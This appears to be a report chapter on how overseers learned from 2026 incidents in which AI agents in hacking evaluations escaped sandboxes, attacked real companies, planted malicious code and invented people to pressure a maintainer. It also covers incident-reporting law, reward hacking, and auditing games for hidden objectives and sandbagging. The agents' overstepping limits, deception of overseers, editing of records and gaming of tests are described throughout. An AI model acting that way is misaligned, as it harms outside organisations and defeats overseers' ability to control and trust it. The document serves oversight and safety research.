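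AI exercises are new enough that most of their findings are still useful, but the findings have begun to repeat. American players in 2025 and European officials in 2026 both wanted governments to be better at assessing an AI model in a crisis. Many of the Americans thought this might require a partnership with AI companies, while the Europeans wanted expertise independent of the developer. If players in 2028 ask for the same thing, the critics will have a stronger case.

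Developers can also test what a discussion leaves out. A company could decide who has the authority to shut down a model, phone that person at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and time how long staff take to stop a test copy.

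## What did the AI break-ins of 2026 teach the people overseeing AI?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI models had attacked real outside computer systems during tests. The best-documented cases began as hacking exercises to find out how much damage a model could do, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such work. These were overseers' first encounters with AI agents that attacked other organisations without being told to. The defender's cycle broke down at several of the same steps as in 1988.

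### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past these limits, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

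Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's network started an investigation, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the activity on its own network but not of the break-in at Hugging Face.

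Nine days from break-in to explanation compares well with the median dwell time of 14 days that Mandiant reported for 2025. But OpenAI had received warnings long before the break-in, as its technical report shows:

- **12 May:** An agent left a note for other agents on an internal software server, which became their message board.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and also saw forbidden internet access.
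- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had knocked out the server, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** The agents had internet access and a message board again.

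Some staff had therefore seen the problem about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July outage did not know the board existed or understand its significance. The main failures were in diagnosing the problem and passing on what people already knew, as in 1988, when Andy Sudduth's warning about the worm was stuck in a mail relay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also draws attention to the 27 June decision to continue the test. Stopping then would have lost some research time, but continuing gave the agents two more weeks.

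In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's initial explanation that the models were after test solutions. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer.

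The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they describe these tools as often unreliable. The terms of their work excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so they did not examine why staff had missed the earlier signals.

### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began searching 141,006 old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

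Irregular, an outside evaluator, had built the exercises. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

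Anthropic's own search missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The company found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the case on 9 September. The gap in its search came to light because an outsider had asked for the records, which is a practical argument for letting outsiders see them.

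In August, Meta confirmed a break-in during testing, CNN reported. The AI Incident Database describes it as an attack on another company's service during a cybersecurity evaluation. In September, Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems, and the Indian Express put the number of companies at three. Irregular, quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, said recent discoveries had pushed the industry into deeper investigations. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own search. The order of events suggests that Meta and Google were similarly influenced, but does not establish it.

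### The UK institute's test

AISI started its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

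On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour. According to Pinsent Masons, they briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI published its account a week later.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what they must not do with it. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty instructions cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The alert came from general network security, since nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

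| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | January, and from April | 25–28 July |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | AISI's security team |
| Time until the tester understood | 9 days | About 7 months for the January case and 3 for the April one | Up to 3 days |
| Further time until disclosure | 1 day | 6 days for the first three cases | 7 days |
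| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |

### Did the testers repeat one another's mistakes?

All four of Anthropic's cases resulted from the same error, and Meta's test was also connected to the internet by accident. OpenAI's and AISI's set-ups failed in other ways. Ciaran Martin, who founded the National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the cases shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring."

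The break-ins also occurred during exercises that the models could not complete as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises, yet those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Two of Anthropic's cases began when the model could not reach its fictional target. The agents had learned to keep trying in situations where a person would usually tell the examiner that the test was broken.

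Confusion between developers and outside testers also contributed. Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas about internet access. A person familiar with outside tests of OpenAI's models told Axios that the organisations involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

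Overseers had plenty of warning that models cheat. In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. For example, when asked to speed up a program, it tampered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether such cheating respected the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On 21 July 2026, four days before its own incident began, AISI reported that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, and that one attempt might have succeeded against a less secure system.

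An AI agent had already pressured a maintainer earlier in 2026, when it published a personal attack on a volunteer at the matplotlib software project who had rejected its code. Anthropic (2026) calls this a real-world warning sign.

Most of these warnings concerned cheating inside a test, where the main harm is a misleading score. Testers seem to have been slow to see that a model that would tamper with a timer might also tamper with another company's server once it was able to. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic concluded that its cases were more severe forms of behaviour it had already described, so the main change was in how much damage the behaviour could do.

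### Replaying an incident

An incident happens once, and its outcome may depend on luck. But developers, unlike an air force studying a lost dogfight, can rerun the model repeatedly with one detail of the incident changed and count how often the model does harm.

Replays overturned part of Anthropic's initial conclusions. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured by the research model that stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted that model from points in the original transcript, the model usually kept attacking. A model that attacks in 70% of runs will stop in the other 30%, so one instance of stopping is weak evidence that it will stop again.

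The replays also showed that two incidents called for different remedies, although the models' behaviour had looked much the same. A description of the incidents could not have shown this. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it believed the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to continue when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

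AISI published its own replay, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on 23 October. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. METR had found the same gap between judgement and behaviour in o3 a year earlier. Giving the model the relevant facts is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent such attacks.

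Instructions may restrain a model better than descriptions of its environment. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary use, including directions to stay within bounds, and found that the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI changed several things at once and was testing different models. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise.

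Newer Claude models did better in both Anthropic's and AISI's replays. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If each model were run twenty times, a gap that large would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and in AISI's replay newer Claude models also said more often than older ones that they were being tested. Their rate of harm against real targets could be lower or higher than in the simulations.

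Overseers can also keep using a replay to test models that weren't involved in the original incident. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Newer models aren't reliably safer, so overseers have to repeat the test with each release.

### Misaligned models or careless testing?

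Several security specialists blamed the testers. McKerchar argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, an article for the security firm Sophos, that the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". In July, Anthropic also considered its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment reasonable practice but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring.

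Better containment would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but it cannot explain why models behaved differently under similar conditions. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The comparison is rough because some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. At OpenAI, some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorised but joined in.

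*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly ordinary. OpenAI's own evidence partly supports this criticism. Its investigators found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in, and that training had rewarded such behaviour. Better network security would not remove behaviour the model had learned in training.

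In September Anthropic changed its mind and attributed its cases to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It also admitted that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. AISI remains less certain about when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. But an agent that rewrites its messages after a challenge is at least trying to mislead somebody. In its October assessment of the UK case, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

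The evidence favours a limited kind of misalignment as the explanation. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four cases were pursuing their own goals, and AISI attributes its agents' actions to trying to finish the exercise. Such a model is still dangerous to anyone who gets in the way of a high score. Careless testing gave the models the opportunity, and it was the part of the problem that overseers could fix within weeks.

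### What changed afterwards

All three organisations said they changed their testing in response to the incidents. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold.

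Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the exercise is solvable, state what is off limits and watch each run live. AISI promised similar controls, and on 1 October it published an update on the changes made and the work remaining.

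OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the test was favourable because OpenAI had studied the same incident while improving its monitoring. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which also reads models' reasoning, would have missed its Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

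Transcripts can also mislead people. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them, while OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both findings may be true, for example if the monitors read a separate record. Still, overseers who rely on transcripts need to know which records an agent can alter.

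The most expensive decision came in September, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's stated reason was these test results, not the break-ins. In August, however, OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements in response to the Hugging Face incident and, separately, to the expected capabilities of its Astra models. The incident probably helped to raise the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but OpenAI might have shelved the model under its old standards too.

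## How can one organisation's AI incident teach the others?

Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins only after OpenAI publicly announced one. Airlines once relied on similar luck to learn from each other's mistakes. In late 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic controller and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but according to NASA (2021) there was no channel for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

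### Aviation's reporting system

The United States opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines, helps to pay for it, but NASA runs it. Pilots can therefore describe their mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes the event online or by post.
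2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to an organisation that could fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
4. They remove everything that identifies the reporter, send back a dated slip as proof of filing, and destroy the original.
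5. They add the anonymous account to a public database. A monthly newsletter reprints extracts from instructive reports.

The slip gives the reporter limited immunity. If the reporter broke a rule, the FAA can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence. The immunity covers inadvertent violations, including those that might have led to an accident, but not violations that involved a crime, an actual accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have filed within ten days and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

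By the end of 2023 ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one alert for every 278 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct the charts.

These examples are good evidence that reports lead to repairs. They don't show how many accidents the system has prevented, because aircraft, training and radar also improved over the same decades. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, controllers' share of the reports rose from about 1% to about 10% after a dedicated reporting programme for controllers began. The most likely reason is that reporting became easier, not that controllers made more mistakes.

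Other industries have found ASRS hard to copy. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting in nine American industries and called ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. But only 23 of 800 companies joined a similar system for railways, also run by NASA, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, because developers compete with one another and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

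### Sharing centres and free riders

Banks and companies in other industries exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which began to appear in the United States in the late 1990s. A bank that suffers an attack sends the centre details such as the attacker's web addresses, and the centre passes them to its other members. Unlike a pilot, who gets protection from a fine for reporting to ASRS, a bank that reports to an ISAC mostly helps its competitors, and it may receive their warnings whether or not it sends any.

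Suppose ten banks each suffer one attack. Reporting its attack to the others costs a bank 3 units in staff time and legal risk, and the warning is worth 1 unit to each of the other nine. If all ten share, each gains 9 units from the others' reports and ends up 6 ahead after its own costs. But a bank that stays silent while the others share keeps all 9. If every bank reasons this way, none of them gains anything because no reports are shared. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in 2003, and also found that companies spend less on their own security when they can rely on information from others.

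The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of an attack with one another and with the government, and protects them from liability for specified kinds of sharing. In the example, if legal risk makes up 2 of the 3 units a company loses by sharing, full protection cuts the loss to 1. The company still does slightly better by staying silent, by 9 units to 8, so a centre may also have to make contributing a condition of membership. The protection is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

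### What exists for AI

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the nearest thing AI developers have to a sharing centre. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the agreement covers three subjects: weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get round their safeguards; threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed safety and security purposes.

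The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of prompts and improved safety protocols. The Forum next plans to try sharing with AI companies that are not members. The update does not count the items shared or describe a specific fix, so outsiders cannot judge how much the information-sharing agreement has achieved.

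The break-ins of 2026 raise doubts about how well the group handles incidents. OpenAI staff had noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in, but Anthropic began searching its own records only after the public announcement. There is no public record of whether OpenAI told other members anything earlier. If it did, the private warning had less effect than the public announcement.

The AI Incident Database, by contrast, is open to everyone. It collects, filters and publishes accounts of harm that members of the public submit. Its founder, McGregor (2026), wanted companies and governments to contribute their own records, but concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He blames liability law, because a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the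 victim's lawyers. Companies have reason to fear this. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could make a company's products safer, but other companies would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to begin with security incidents because they have long experience of collecting security flaws. He also points to H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define the kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting.

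President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an information-sharing centre for AI, and the US government has been planning one since. Cybersecurity Dive reports that officials were reviewing a draft plan but had no timetable. The centre does not appear to have opened, and the White House has meanwhile created other bodies. In July 2026 it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

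Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a presidential AI task force adopted its charter in October. The task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 12 November it discussed national standards for these reports but had not adopted any. Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA, the cybersecurity agency that had been working on the sharing centre, was missing from public discussion of the task force. Officials may therefore have to rebuild the industry relationships that CISA already had.

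In August the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Channel Dive reports that members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to legal and security limits. They would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data. The exchange would then look for common causes and publish recommendations. Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind it, so the exchange might begin without the two companies whose incidents prompted much of the interest.

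### What the law requires

A law can overcome the free-rider problem by making reports compulsory. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term in the same way. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of incident it covers:

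1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law sets this threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

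In California, an AI developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report incidents to the state.

The European Union's AI Act uses a broader list of harms. It requires a report after a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies must report infrastructure disruptions within 2 days, deaths within 10 and other cases within 15. These reports go to national regulators, while developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the European AI Office. A company can send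 an incomplete report first and add details later.

### The Hugging Face test

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the states' definition to the Hugging Face break-in a few days after OpenAI announced it. Nobody had died or suffered injury and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. The fourth has several conditions, and the break-in has to meet all of them:

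| Condition | Why the break-in may meet it | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions to finish its test | They may simply have used every available means, without hiding anything |
| Not an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment, not attacks on real companies | It was still an evaluation of hacking |
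| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a real attack without human direction | The harm was far from mass injury or damage |

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which makes it easier to argue that there was deception. The third condition remains doubtful, however. Anthropic's cases fit the definition even less well, because its models were attacking outside organisations rather than subverting Anthropic's monitoring.

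A developer therefore has to settle questions about deception and catastrophic risk before it can decide whether the law requires a report, but answering them may take an investigation that only a report would start. Even a compulsory report has to include little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would rather require reports of events likely to change governments' understanding of a risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard.

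That would cover the break-ins, but companies could dispute what counts as "unexpected", and they have exploited such leeway before. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Under these laws, companies did not report thefts even when the intruder had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

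A trigger that staff can observe directly would be harder to evade. For example, a law could require a short report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's computers without permission, regardless of why it did so or how little damage it caused. OpenAI could have applied that rule on the day it found the Hugging Face credentials.

Developers also aren't always the first to know about an incident. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood it. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The operators of a reporting system would sometimes learn of an incident sooner if they accepted accounts from victims and outside testers.

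### Which incidents would the rules miss?

The same weakness appears across a wider range of cases. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria include whether AI helped to cause the incident, whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe and reversible the harm is, and whether it was a near miss. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, trigger an immediate response even if nobody has been harmed yet.

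They applied the criteria to ten incidents, including espionage, deepfakes and a disrupted terrorist plot. They classed five as needing an international response and two as worth an alert, and discarded the other three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to an AI system.

Gomez and colleagues then identified ways current laws would hide serious problems. Most laws require a report only after harm is confirmed, whereas the World Health Organization's rules require notification of a single case of smallpox. Laws also tend to judge incidents one at a time. At the peak of one deepfake incident, users of the Grok chatbot were creating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Each image might rank as moderate harm, even though together they rank as severe. EU rules address this problem in finance by requiring banks and other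 financial firms to count computer failures with the same root cause together.

Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that figure counted as an incident, companies would be reporting one constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing banks' approach to fraud losses, which is to set a normal level and report unusual increases. AI companies would first have to agree on what to count.

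The exercise is more convincing as a search for gaps than as proof that the eight criteria work, because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the answers. Two of the five top ratings, for deepfakes and psychological harm, were also judgement calls, since neither case reached the required severity in any single category of harm. The categories are also unclear in other places. An escape like OpenAI's would probably count as a loss of control and trigger an immediate response. But Gomez and colleagues gave only an alert rating to the case of the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer, although they had chosen it as an example of lost control.

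### Objections and remedies

Fear of lawsuits is probably the most serious obstacle to reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Protecting all records of an incident could leave injured people without evidence, but lawmakers could protect only the report and leave the original logs available to courts. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also limits its protection, excluding accidents and crimes.

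Liability can also make companies safer. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari that found identity-theft complaints fell by about 10% in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. But the threat of punishment discourages candour, so Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be needed, one for learning and one for holding companies to account.

Trade secrets are harder to protect in AI than in aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 2,040 reports a week in 2023, so a pilot is hard to identify once the name is removed. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a description of the model or the test may be enough to identify the company. Instead of relying on anonymity, a reporting body could limit who reads the full account and publish a shorter version. Arnold and Llerena also propose combining several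 companies' reports before release.

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and companies worry that it might apply to meetings about safety. The Frontier Model Forum addresses this by limiting what its members share and how they use it. If companies reported incidents to a government agency or another neutral recipient instead of to one another, that would reduce the problem further.

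Published details of an incident can help attackers, as the rapid attacks on newly repaired versions of Firefox showed, and may also enter the training data of later models. But different readers need different details. OpenAI's agents escaped by using a previously unknown software flaw, which the software's maker needed to hear about immediately and in confidence. Other testers mainly needed to know that agents had escaped and that nobody had stopped the test, and keeping this secret would have protected no one.

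The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions would bury important reports under trivial ones, and prefers to leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Its members have an interest in lighter reporting duties, but the volunteers who had to reject mistaken reports about curl faced the same problem. Near misses are still too useful to leave out. In one hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. ASRS analysts read every report briefly and only some in depth. AI developers could likewise send a few lines at first, and a full account only if an analyst asks for one. For most near misses, a periodic summary would be enough.

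### From reports to lessons

Collecting incident reports is easier than analysing them. InvestigateWest found some years ago that ASRS was fully processing only 20% of the reports it received, with about ten part-time experts and a budget that had not grown since 1997. NASA's figures suggest that the strain continued. From 2014 to 2023, ASRS received about 45% of all the reports in its history but issued only about 21% of its alerts. This lower rate doesn't prove that analysts missed anything, since many of the newer reports may describe hazards they already knew about, but it shows that more reports will not bring a proportional increase in lessons.

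Wei and Heim describe learning as a process in which someone investigates an incident, compares it with others, changes a system and checks whether the change worked. The AI field has no agreed method for most of these steps. A date and a summary would not be enough to begin an investigation. Arnold and Llerena list what investigators need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took and whether staff had seen similar behaviour before. The last question was the most revealing at OpenAI, because staff there had seen the warning signs weeks earlier.

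The information also has to reach someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from passing on companies' assessments of their internal AI use, because the federal government has more national security expertise and authority. The EU's law allows regulators to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so American and European officials could learn from each other's reports.

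Organisations may respond to the same news very differently. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests, while the UK AI Security Institute went ahead with one that had open internet access and no dedicated monitoring. The institute already had plenty of information about the danger. An alert asking each recipient to check its tests' internet access and monitoring, and to reply by a set date, might have helped more than another description of the incident.

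AI developers can also share an incident in a form that others can run, which airlines usually cannot do. If a company turns a break-in into a simulated test and removes the sensitive details, other developers can find out whether their models behave the same way. A reporting body could distribute these tests with its alerts and publish how many recipients changed something as a result.

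## Can overseers practise on AI systems made to misbehave?

Simulating a past break-in shows whether a model would repeat it, but doesn't let overseers practise finding unreported flaws. For that, researchers use model organisms, AI models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. Unlike Top Gun's imitation MiGs, a model organism can let overseers practise against an opponent nobody has encountered, if its builders have guessed roughly what that opponent will be like.

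In an auditing game, a red team trains a flaw into a model and usually trains the model not to admit it. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. Because the red team knows the flaw, it can tell the blue team exactly what they missed, which nobody can do after an audit of a real model.

### The first games

Marks and colleagues proposed the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden aim of earning high scores in training instead of doing what its users wanted, then trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal that aim. Four teams of researchers looked for the aim, and three found it. The paper also introduced a technique that later auditors reused, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when writing as the assistant may reveal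 it when writing as the user.

Three successes out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The game also had no harmless models, so it could not measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

The UK's AISI included harmless models in the next large game, which it ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, which was about models that hide their abilities during tests, or "sandbag". Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

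The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. Cedar imitated a weaker model on most tasks, while Oak did badly only on hacking tasks. The other three were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a larger one.

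The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to study the models, then another 80 in which they could also train them. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
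| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

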